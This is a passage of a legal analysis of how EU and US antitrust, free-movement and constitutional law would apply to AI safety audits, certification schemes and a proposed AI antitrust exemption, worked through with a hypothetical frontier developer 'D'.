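In 2021, twelve European football clubs announced a new competition, the Super League. FIFA and UEFA, which govern football and earn money from their own competitions, threatened to ban the clubs and players involved. The International Skating Union had threatened to ban speed skaters, at one time for life, if they competed in events it had not authorized. In the two 2023 judgments, the Court held that organizations in this position may require prior approval, but only under clear criteria and procedures that prevent them from favoring themselves. Without such safeguards, the rules restrict competition by object, and a dominant organization also abuses its position under Article 102.

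An audit body run by developers would therefore need rules of roughly this kind:

| Requirement | A rule likely to fail | A safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | A developer learns the pass mark after the test | The body publishes its criteria before the audit starts |
| Objective | Board members must feel confident in a developer's safety culture | An auditor checks named practices against evidence |
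| Precise | Testing for biological risk must be "adequate" | The standard lists the tests and the results that count as failure |
| Non-discriminatory | Members' existing models are exempt | Members must pass the same audit by the same date |
| Open to review | A committee of rivals hears appeals | Independent experts hear appeals, and a court can review the result |

Precision is the hardest requirement to meet for AI because tests go out of date quickly. A body could revise its thresholds every few months and still be precise, as long as it announced each change in advance and applied it to everyone.

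Audit decisions must also be open to meaningful review. Skaters could challenge the union's decisions only before an arbitration court in Switzerland, and Swiss judges could not refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. The Court held that this made the infringement worse. Developers that sent all disputes over failed audits to private arbitration outside the EU would risk the same finding.

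### Private certificates that firms cannot do without

D might also use the EU's rules on free movement, which normally restrict governments. In *Fra.bo v. DVGW* (2012), the Court of Justice applied those rules to a private certifier. DVGW, a German industry association, had certified copper water-pipe fittings made by Fra.bo, an Italian company. DVGW later introduced a test that exposed the fittings' rubber seals to water at 110°C for 3,000 hours. Fra.bo did not provide a report showing that its seals had passed, and DVGW withdrew the certificate.

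DVGW was a private association, and German law did not require its certificate. But the law presumed that certified fittings met the legal requirements, DVGW was the only body that could issue the certificate, and almost all German customers bought only certified fittings. The Court concluded that DVGW in effect controlled access to the German market, so the rules on free movement of goods applied to it. The Court did not decide whether the 3,000-hour test was justified.

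This could help D where competition law does not, because D would not have to prove an agreement between competitors or a dominant position. But D would need facts similar to Fra.bo's. If a member state presumed that models with one private body's certificate complied with its safety law, and customers then refused to buy models without it, D could make much the same argument as Fra.bo. A certificate that a cloud provider requires under its own contracts would probably not be enough, because no law gives it special status.

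*Fra.bo* also concerned goods, while developers mostly sell access to models as a service. The Court has applied the rules on free movement of services to private organizations too, but those rules protect companies established in the EU, so D would probably have to sue through a European subsidiary.

### When a cloud provider is dominant

A cloud provider's own certification rule falls under Article 102 only if the provider is dominant. Under guidelines the Commission adopted in September 2026, dominance remains generally unlikely, though possible, below a 40% market share (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, AWS has 30% of the European cloud market and Azure has 25%. D would therefore have to define a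 narrower market, such as computing power suitable for training frontier models.

D could instead argue that AWS and Microsoft are dominant together, since their combined share is 55%. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), companies can hold a collective dominant position without an agreement if they tacitly coordinate. They must be able to settle on a common policy, see whether the others follow it and deter anyone who deviates, and competitors and customers must be unable to undermine the arrangement. A published certification rule is easy to monitor, but D would struggle to show how one provider would punish another for serving D, or why Google and the fast-growing smaller providers couldn't take D's business.

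If D did prove dominance, the next issue would be whether it also had to show that the provider was indispensable. Indispensability was decisive in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted to pay a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to include it in Mediaprint's home-delivery network. The Court held that Mediaprint could refuse unless access was indispensable. Bronner could use the post, shops and newsstands instead, even if they were less convenient. It was also not enough that a newspaper as small as his couldn't afford its own network.

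The Court took a different approach in *Alphabet and Others* (2025), the Android Auto case. Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X, an Italian energy company, asked Google to make Android Auto work with an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Google refused, citing security and the effort needed to create a template for such apps. The Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court held that access did not have to be indispensable, because Google had opened Android Auto to other companies' apps and had not built it solely for its own use.

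Cloud providers build data centers largely to rent them out, so the Android Auto rule should apply to most of what D wants to buy. *Bronner* would still apply to chips that a provider installed only to train its own models. For those chips, D would have to show that it had no real or potential substitute, and a slower or more expensive supplier could count as a substitute.

A provider could object that the Android Auto case concerned software, which Google could open to one more app without removing another. If a provider gives D 50,000 scarce chips, nobody else can use them. The Commission's definition of access restrictions also covers infrastructure, so this objection would probably not make the *Bronner* test apply. But the shortage of chips might be a good reason to refuse D or offer it fewer.

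Even when the *Bronner* test does not apply, D must prove that the refusal departs from normal competition and is capable of excluding competitors. Some of the European Commission's examples fit D's situation, such as cutting off an existing customer that competes with the supplier and has placed ordinary orders, imposing unfair conditions, or taking too long to answer a request for access. D's case would be strongest against a dominant provider that trained its own models and exempted them from the audit. To win in the United States, D would usually need to show monopoly power and conduct similar to canceling the ski ticket in *Aspen Skiing*.

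The Commission also treats the *Superleague* rule as part of Article 102. If a dominant firm has both regulatory and commercial functions, rules that let it shut out competitors at its discretion are harmful by their very nature, and the firm is very unlikely to be able to justify them. D would argue that a provider that chooses which certificates to accept is regulating the industry. The provider could fairly reply that its rule applies only to its customers, whereas UEFA claimed authority over every professional club in Europe. The EU courts have not settled this, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind them.

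### Safety as a defense for the provider

A dominant provider can justify a refusal by showing that it was objectively necessary, and the provider bears the burden of proof. It may protect the security of its own services. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it could reasonably require D to run its agents on isolated machines and let the provider cut them off in an emergency.

The provider has much less freedom to police D's products for the sake of the public. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns tried to keep competitors' nails out of its guns, claiming that the nails were dangerous. The EU court ruled that a dominant firm may not act on its own initiative to eliminate products that it regards, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous. Hilti could have complained to the safety authorities but had not. A provider that wanted to keep D's model off the market because it might help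 terrorists would face the same objection.

The European Commission accepts, however, that a dominant firm may pursue a public-interest aim such as product safety if the aim is genuine and objectively defined. The definition can come from legislation, soft law (official rules that are not legally binding) or an impartial standards process. A provider that used an independent standard would be in a better position than one that wrote its own. It would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, which could be difficult if D offered to accept isolation and continuous monitoring. If nobody at the provider recorded the safety concern in internal documents before D complained, it will look like an excuse.

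### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services. On June 25, 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be designated too, although neither meets the Act's usual numerical thresholds. Its announcement, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), cites their size, the difficulty of switching provider, and the growing importance of their AI tools and partnerships to customers choosing a cloud service.

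No cloud service had been designated by early December. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules, sources say*, dated November 30, cites two people with direct knowledge who expected a final decision within weeks. Amazon says the European market is already competitive and complains of overlapping regulations, and Microsoft says regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. If the Commission designated both services at the end of December, they would have to comply by about the end of June 2027.

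Designation would probably not give D the right to rent chips without a certificate. The current duties limit self-preferencing and require interoperability and data portability, which would help D move its data to another provider. The Act's requirement of fair access terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not cloud services. That could change, because the Commission is also investigating whether the existing duties work for the cloud. CNA's sources said AWS and Azure would face new conditions but did not describe them.

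Designation also would not prove that either company is dominant under Article 102. D would still have to define a market and show the provider's power in it, but could use the Commission's findings on the difficulty of switching as evidence.

### Conduct that the law compels

A company does not breach Articles 101 or 102 if national legislation requires its conduct or removes every opportunity to compete, because the company has then made no decision of its own that competition law could punish. The Court of Justice set out this defense in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), a case about the organization that French law had put in charge of off-course betting on horse races. If the law leaves some room for competition, the company remains responsible for its own conduct.

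*Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), or CIF, concerned a consortium of Italian match manufacturers. Italian law had made membership compulsory and given the consortium the task of dividing production among its members. The Court held that a national competition authority must disregard a law that forces companies to break EU competition rules. Companies cannot be punished for what the law required of them before the authority's decision became final, but they can be punished for such conduct afterward. If the law merely encouraged their conduct, the authority can punish them even for what they did before the decision, though it must take the encouragement into account.

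Official support alone is therefore no defense. The Commission fined French farmers' and slaughterhouse federations for agreeing on minimum beef prices in 2001, during the mad cow disease crisis, even though the French agriculture minister had encouraged the agreement.

If several signatories of the Code of Practice agreed not to do business with another developer because it refused outside evaluators, they would have a hard time arguing that the Code required this. They chose to sign the Code, and Meta's refusal to sign shows that they had an alternative. The Code commits them to having their own models evaluated, but does not require them to punish a developer that declines. They also decide which qualified evaluators to hire for their own models, so an agreement to use only one firm would be their own conduct too. The Code could still help them show that independent evaluation has a legitimate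 aim.

If a member state prohibited data centers from hosting uncertified frontier models, a cloud provider could refuse D in that country without breaching Article 102. But if the provider applied the same rule across Europe, or accepted only one of several certificates that the law allowed, it would be responsible for that decision. Where the law left the provider no choice, D's dispute would be with the member state, and D could argue, as in *MOTOE*, that the state had unlawfully given D's competitors control over the certificates.

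## Government action, exemptions and official guidance as protection from antitrust claims

American law also protects some companies that carry out government policy, but a government's approval is rarely enough. A state can exempt an audit arrangement from the Sherman Act if state officials supervise it, and federal regulation occasionally has the same effect. Weaker measures reduce the damages a plaintiff can collect, and the weakest indicate to developers how enforcement agencies are likely to react. If D proved that an audit arrangement had cost it $100 million, the defendants might owe $300 million, $100 million or nothing, depending on their protection.

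### State-action immunity

State-action immunity protects conduct that carries out a state's policy, even if it restricts competition. A legislature has this immunity automatically when it passes a law. Private companies acting under the law must pass the two-part test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must have clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition, and it must actively supervise their conduct.

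In *Midcal*, California required wine producers to set resale prices and wholesalers to charge them. The state accused Midcal, a wholesaler, of selling wine below the set price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the arrangement was not immune from antitrust law. It found California's policy clear enough, but the state only enforced the prices producers chose, without setting them or checking whether they were reasonable.

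*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) extended the supervision requirement to some state agencies. Practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court ruled 6–3 that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates needs supervision, just as a private group does. The supervisor must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, not merely be able to do so, and must have the power to veto or change them. The supervisor also must not be active in the market.

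Justice Alito objected in dissent that the board was a state agency doing the job the legislature had given it, and that judges would struggle to tell when market participants control a board. His first point has some force for AI, because many of the people who could write a good test for a frontier model work for developers. A state can still use these people under the majority's rule if an official with enough expertise takes responsibility for the result.

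Developers need little protection from antitrust claims to comply with the Illinois audit duty. The legislature imposed the duty directly and each developer hires its own auditor, so developers can comply without agreeing on anything with a competitor. If they agreed to all hire the same audit firm, they could not claim immunity, because the Act lets each developer choose its own. The Act's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" would not give them immunity either, because it does not require any official to review the standards that private groups write.

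California's register of auditors should also be safe from antitrust claims as long as civil servants run it, because they don't sell audits. The SB 813 working groups, which will include developers' engineers, carry more risk. The law leaves audits voluntary, so it is hard to argue that the state meant to replace competition. If agency staff study a proposed standard and adopt it themselves, the decision is the state's. But the state's invitation to join a working group does not protect engineers who privately agree that their employers will boycott developers that ignore the standard.

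Suppose Illinois let a nine-member council write a binding audit standard, and developers' employees held five of the seats. The council would need active state supervision to be protected from antitrust claims. A rule that each standard takes effect unless an official objects within 30 days would not be enough if no official read the standards. The Supreme Court rejected a similar system in *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), where insurers had filed joint rates and officials in two states had at most checked the arithmetic. The council would be much better protected if an official with technical staff examined why it had chosen a particular pass mark and could change it. The state would have to compete with AI companies to hire that staff.

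### When the Sherman Act displaces a state law

D might claim that the audit law itself conflicts with the Sherman Act. *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986) would make this difficult. In that case, landlords argued that rent ceilings adopted by Berkeley's voters amounted to price-fixing. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the city had imposed the ceilings on its own authority, so landlords who obeyed them had not agreed on anything. D's argument against the Illinois Act would fail for the same reason.

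The Court distinguished laws that enforce decisions made by private firms, such as the wine-pricing law in *Midcal*. A state that fined D for failing whatever standard an association of developers currently used would be letting D's rivals write the rule. To have the law struck down on its face, D would have to show that the law required or authorized conduct that always violates the Sherman Act, or put irresistible pressure on companies to violate the Act. Even then, the state could save the law by actively supervising the association.

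### Asking a government to adopt a private standard

Developers may also lobby a state to adopt the audit standard they prefer. The Supreme Court established petitioning immunity in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), after railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws against long-distance trucking. Companies may generally seek government action even if they hope to hurt a competitor. The immunity does not cover a sham, such as when a company repeatedly files baseless objections to delay a competitor's permit.

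The immunity can also protect a private body whose decisions a state has chosen to rely on. The American Bar Association (ABA), a private association of lawyers, accredits law schools, and most states required applicants to have graduated from an accredited school to take the bar examination. When the ABA refused to accredit a low-cost school in Andover, Massachusetts, the school sued, claiming that the ABA had conspired to keep it out of the market.

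A federal appeals court ruled for the ABA in *Massachusetts School of Law v. American Bar Association* (1997). The ABA was not liable for harm caused by the states' bar admission rules, because the states had chosen to rely on its accreditation and could stop doing so. The school also claimed that the ABA's refusal to accredit it had damaged its reputation, but the court treated that damage as incidental to the ABA's advice to the states.

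An AI audit body could benefit from the same reasoning. Suppose a state forbids hospitals from buying models without the body's certificate, and D loses $70 million in hospital sales. D loses another $30 million because several online marketplaces have agreed among themselves to remove uncertified models. Petitioning immunity would probably prevent D from recovering the $70 million from the audit body, since the state's decision caused that loss. The $30 million loss resulted from a private agreement, and *Allied Tube* suggests that lobbying the state would not protect that agreement.

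Government reliance on a private body also does not protect everything the body does from antitrust claims. In 1995 the Justice Department sued the American Bar Association (ABA), alleging that law-school staff had taken control of the accreditation process and used it to raise their own pay. The ABA settled and agreed to stop using accreditation to influence faculty salaries. An audit body that made developers buy extra services from its members would risk a similar case.

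### Federal regulation and official encouragement

Congress can exempt conduct expressly, as it did for insurers. Courts can also infer an exemption when antitrust law would clearly conflict with a system of federal regulation. *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007) is the leading modern case on this implied immunity. Investors claimed that large banks had made them pay inflated commissions, or promise to buy more shares later at higher prices, in exchange for shares in popular new companies. The Supreme Court dismissed their antitrust claims after considering four points:

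1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, had the authority to supervise these practices.
2. It was using that authority.
3. There was a serious risk that securities law and antitrust law would impose conflicting requirements on the banks.
4. The practices were central to the markets that securities law regulates.

The Court dismissed the claims even though it assumed that the SEC had disapproved of the alleged conduct. Banks have to cooperate to sell new shares, and the line between lawful and unlawful cooperation is fine. The Court worried that different juries would draw that line in different places and that banks would then avoid useful cooperation too.

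Frontier developers could make a similar argument about safety work, but they have no equivalent of the SEC, and the White House Accord did not create one. If Congress created a regulator that approved audit standards and monitored how developers used them, developers that followed an approved standard might gain implied immunity. D would then have to take its complaint to the regulator, and would get no compensation unless the new law provided for it. Congress could preserve antitrust claims by saying so in the law, as it did in the telephone law at issue in *Trinko*.

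Encouragement from officials, even from the White House, does not give comparable protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep prices up during the Depression. They argued that federal officials had known about the program and encouraged it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not followed it. The Court said the companies' programs were not immune even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them".

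President Trump's signature on the Accord therefore does not protect any agreement the companies make under it. His support might make the Justice Department less willing to prosecute, but a future administration could take a different view, and private plaintiffs can sue without the government's permission.

### Reduced liability for joint research and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 and has since broadened, reduces the legal risk of joint research without removing it. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint venture, even if its members have notified no one. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, for conduct that the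 notice covers. The notice must name the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives. A defendant can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or made in bad faith.

Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify for the Act's protection, because it covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Five developers that jointly designed a test for biological-weapons knowledge would fit this description fairly easily. They would lose that protection if they agreed not to sell any model that failed the test, since the Act excludes agreements that restrict output or marketing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore describes the Act's safe harbor as partial.

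Congress extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body must develop voluntary consensus standards through an open and balanced procedure, with due process and a right of appeal, and notify the agencies within 90 days of starting the work. The protection covers writing and interpreting standards and using them in "conformity assessment", which should include an audit by the body itself. With this protection, the $7.5 million judgment against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in *Hydrolevel* would have been about $2.5 million plus interest.

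The protection for standards bodies does not cover the companies that take part in them. If D's rivals used an audit body to exclude D, the body might owe only single damages while the rivals still owed treble damages. The protection also does not cover an independent firm that audits developers against someone else's standard, because such a firm is not a standards body.

| Defendant in D's claim | Legal test | Damages on a proven $100 million loss, before interest and fees |
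|---|---|---|
| Developers without statutory protection | Per se rule or rule of reason | $300 million |
| Developers in a notified research venture | Rule of reason | $100 million |
| A notified standards body | Rule of reason | $100 million |
| Developers that take part in the standards body | Per se rule or rule of reason | $300 million |

The relative difference grows when some defendants settle. Each antitrust defendant is liable for the whole award and cannot make the others contribute, and courts generally subtract settlements after trebling the loss. If four of five developers paid D $15 million each to settle, the fifth would owe $240 million without the Act's protection and $40 million with it. Without that protection, a developer with a good defense might therefore settle only because it feared being the last defendant left.

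Compulsory audits don't fit easily into this system, because the Act protects *voluntary* standards. A body that writes a standard for anyone to use probably keeps its protection if a state later makes the standard compulsory, since governments often adopt private codes. It is less clear that the body is protected if it writes the standard from the start as a condition that every developer must meet. The Act should not protect developers who enforce the standard by jointly refusing to deal with D, because their refusal is neither research nor standards development.

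### The dispute over an AI exemption

On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on that pace, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. These requests went well beyond audits, which developers can already agree to undergo with little antitrust risk.

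Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty prevents cooperation that courts would allow. A company's lawyer gets little credit for approving a harmless meeting but may expose the company to treble damages by approving an unlawful one. The International Center for Law & Economics observes that the resulting harm is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies never start. Felstead gives a possible example. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models already on the market, perhaps because they feared scrutiny. This is fairly weak evidence, since each company also had an obvious commercial reason to hide its unreleased models from the other.

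Better evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes his testimony about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He said that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and that the Forum's members had discussed how to identify it but, because of antitrust concerns, had "not had a conversation about how to counter it".

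Antitrust officials from both parties have been skeptical. In a remark quoted on Mondaq, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that large developers could accept costly rules, cooperate on them legally and leave smaller competitors struggling to keep up. Some smaller technology companies share that concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. D would have reason to agree, because an exemption for its rivals could remove its best claim against them.

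Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request "a ruse".

OpenAI has given the skeptics some support. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Fear of antitrust law evidently had not stopped those talks. But they appear to have been about safety cooperation in general, and Lehane's statement is little evidence of whether the companies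 could lawfully agree to stop training a model.

The two sides are partly talking about different conduct. Kanter is probably right about sharing test methods or descriptions of attacks, but his answer is less convincing for a joint pause, which limits output. Felstead suggests amending the joint-research law, a narrower change than a general waiver. The amendment would allow output limits with a demonstrable link to a specific risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

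Experts seem to favor something less than an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether competing AI firms should get special protection to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to the long history of industries writing anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said that letting courts weigh safety against competition would conflict with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) and encourage companies to offer many other social justifications for restricting competition.

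### What the pending bill would protect

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a limited antitrust exemption. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in July 2026, weeks before Amodei's essay. It covers risks such as help with biological or cyber weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

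The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with these risks. Developers could, for example, share the results of dangerous-capability tests or help one another repair a safety monitor. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI after sending the Justice Department a written notice that identifies the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for the department's approval.

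A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk, although an insubstantial part of its action could serve another purpose. If it received information or assistance, it would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information or assistance for other purposes. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

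Just Security concludes that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The article is not neutral, since it was written by members of an institute that developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors. The bill's wording also leaves a gap that matters to D. The bill expressly excludes boycotts from its first part but not from its second. The second part covers agreements to limit the "training" or "release" of AI, without requiring that the AI belong to the companies making the agreement.

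D's rivals could therefore notify the department that they would deny D computing power until it passed an audit for biological risks. They would argue that they were limiting the training of a dangerous model. D would reply that they also had a substantial commercial purpose, which was to win its customers. Courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so D might well win. But the department would have to keep the notice confidential, and D might not learn of the plan until it lost its supplier. Congress could close the gap by extending the boycott exclusion to the second part or limiting that part to the companies' own models.

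The exemption had not become law by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Bloomberg's source, relayed by Asianet Newsable, also said that the Schiff–Banks proposal was in that bill. But Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill in late November, so the final version may not include the exemption.

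### Agency guidance and its limits

Agencies can act faster than Congress by explaining which agreements they do not plan to challenge. From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that the agencies would not challenge collaborations in a "safety zone", where the participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The largest frontier developers would probably exceed that share if they all joined one audit agreement, but a few small developers could have used the safety zone to share the cost of designing tests.

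The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They said the text no longer reflected court decisions or modern methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies offered no replacement. Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) reports that they told businesses to consult the statutes and case law.

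On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines but announced no date for issuing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked specifically for guidance on AI safety in its comment. Comments closed in May. AI Central reported in the summer that no replacement had appeared, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), published in July, describes the revision as still in progress. The Chamber's panelists were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

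The antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity offers a model. Companies had hesitated to warn competitors about computer attacks because lawyers told them that sharing information might break antitrust law. The agencies responded that properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as the signature of an attack, were unlikely to cause problems. They could issue a similar statement telling AI auditors that they may warn several developers about a newly discovered way to bypass safety filters. It would be less useful to developers that wanted to coordinate release dates, because the 2014 statement covered technical threats, not business plans.

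In September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. That changed within three weeks, if Koenig's report of approaches to regulators is right.

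Even a favorable agency statement would not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law, as Just Security points out. A judge in a private lawsuit might find the guidance persuasive but would not have to follow it. Congress therefore followed the 2014 statement with a statutory exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, which became law in December 2015.

Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter stating its current enforcement intentions toward conduct they propose. The department can still sue later if the facts or its views change, and it will not review conduct that has already begun. The FTC offers a similar service through advisory opinions. Both often take months, so they are poorly suited to responding to a newly discovered dangerous capability.

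A common audit standard is better suited to business review, because developers can plan it in advance. They could submit the proposed rules, the membership of the drafting committee and the controls on confidential information, and promise not to refuse business to anyone who declined the audit. ProMarket notes that companies most often use the procedure for joint ventures and information sharing, which are similar. The department might ask for changes that would help D, such as a seat for smaller developers or a choice of auditors. If the developers later cut D off anyway, the department's letter would not cover that conduct, and D could use their promise as evidence that the boycott was unnecessary.

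## Constitutional limits and the conflict between state and federal law

When a legislature orders an audit, D has no agreement among rivals to challenge, so it would have to challenge the statute itself. It could argue that the law hands government power to a private auditor, makes D publish criticism of itself, exposes its records to an unlawful search, or regulates business in other states. It could also argue that federal law overrides the state law. An annual audit duty like the one in Illinois would probably survive, although a court might strike down the duty to publish the report. A court would be much more likely to strike down a law that let a private auditor block a release on its own authority.

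### Government power in private hands

Private nondelegation, which limits how much power a legislature may hand to private bodies, goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had created a code for the coal industry. Producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal could set maximum working hours for all code members if representatives of most miners agreed. Companies paid a 15% tax on their sales, but those that accepted the code got nine-tenths of it back. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the companies bound by them. D would object to an audit standard written by its rivals on much the same ground.

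Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law. Boards of coal producers now proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

The Court relied on the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and a private nonprofit estimates each quarter how much money the fund needs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the companies' payments. The Court upheld the system 6–3 because the nonprofit only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions. A private group could therefore draft an audit standard for a federal agency, as long as the agency had the final say.

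Private bodies that enforce rules against particular companies are a harder case. In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and track safety. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over those rules, so Congress let the commission change them. Three appeals courts then accepted the amended rulemaking system but split over enforcement. The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers in 2024 because the Authority could investigate and punish people before the commission got involved. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ruled the other way. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court vacated all three decisions and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*, without indicating who was right.

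### The expulsion of Alpine Securities

*Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024) involves the closest parallel to an auditor that can shut a developer out of the market. FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates nearly all American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. A broker that deals with the public must in practice belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts it out of business.

Alpine, a broker in Salt Lake City, began charging customers $5,000 a month per account. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had taken and misused customers' money and securities. The panel ordered Alpine to stop the conduct and also ordered its expulsion, which Alpine appealed within FINRA. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of disobeying the order to stop and began an expedited proceeding to expel it immediately.

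Alpine sued, claiming that FINRA was using government power without enough government control. The trial judge refused to intervene, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., partly reversed that decision 2–1. An expulsion in the expedited proceeding would take effect at once. Alpine could ask the SEC to suspend it, but the SEC did not have to agree, and its full review might come only after Alpine had closed.

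The majority held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body may not expel a firm in this way before the government reviews the decision. FINRA could continue the hearing, but it could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the result or the deadline for requesting review had passed. The third judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding.

The ruling was preliminary and did not depend on whether Alpine had treated its customers honestly. Its drawback is that a dishonest broker can stay in business while the SEC considers the case.

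### An auditor that can block a release

These cases suggest that a federal statute may let a private auditor find that a model has failed, but should let that finding block the model's release only after a government official has reviewed it and agreed. As with state-action immunity, the official would have to review the substance of the finding. The auditor should have no stake in a competing developer.

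Under this rule, D could release a dangerous model while the official was still reading the audit report. A statute could prevent this by letting the official, rather than the auditor, impose a short hold. A ten-day hold would cost D about $14 million at the earlier estimate of $42 million a month, compared with about $250 million for six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the pending AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security direct emergency power to order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

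A law that prohibits release without a certificate raises the same problem less visibly, because an auditor can stop D from releasing its model by declining to sign. The government would answer that D never had permission to release the model, whereas Alpine was already in business. D would reply that it loses its sales either way. D's argument would be weaker if it could choose among several auditors, and weaker still if it could apply directly to the agency when they all refused.

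The Illinois Act largely avoids this problem. The auditor only writes a report, the attorney general decides whether to sue, and a judge decides on any penalty.

Federal limits on delegation by Congress also do not apply directly to state legislatures, whose powers to delegate depend on state constitutions. Some states limit delegation strictly. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a foundation, run by cotton growers, that charged other growers for controlling an insect pest. The factors the court considered included whether a state agency reviewed the foundation's decisions and whether the foundation's members had a financial interest in them.

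The federal guarantee of due process still applies to every state. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbors veto a home for poor elderly people, because the neighbors could refuse for selfish reasons. A state law that let D's rivals veto D's models would be open to the same objection.

### Published audit reports and free speech

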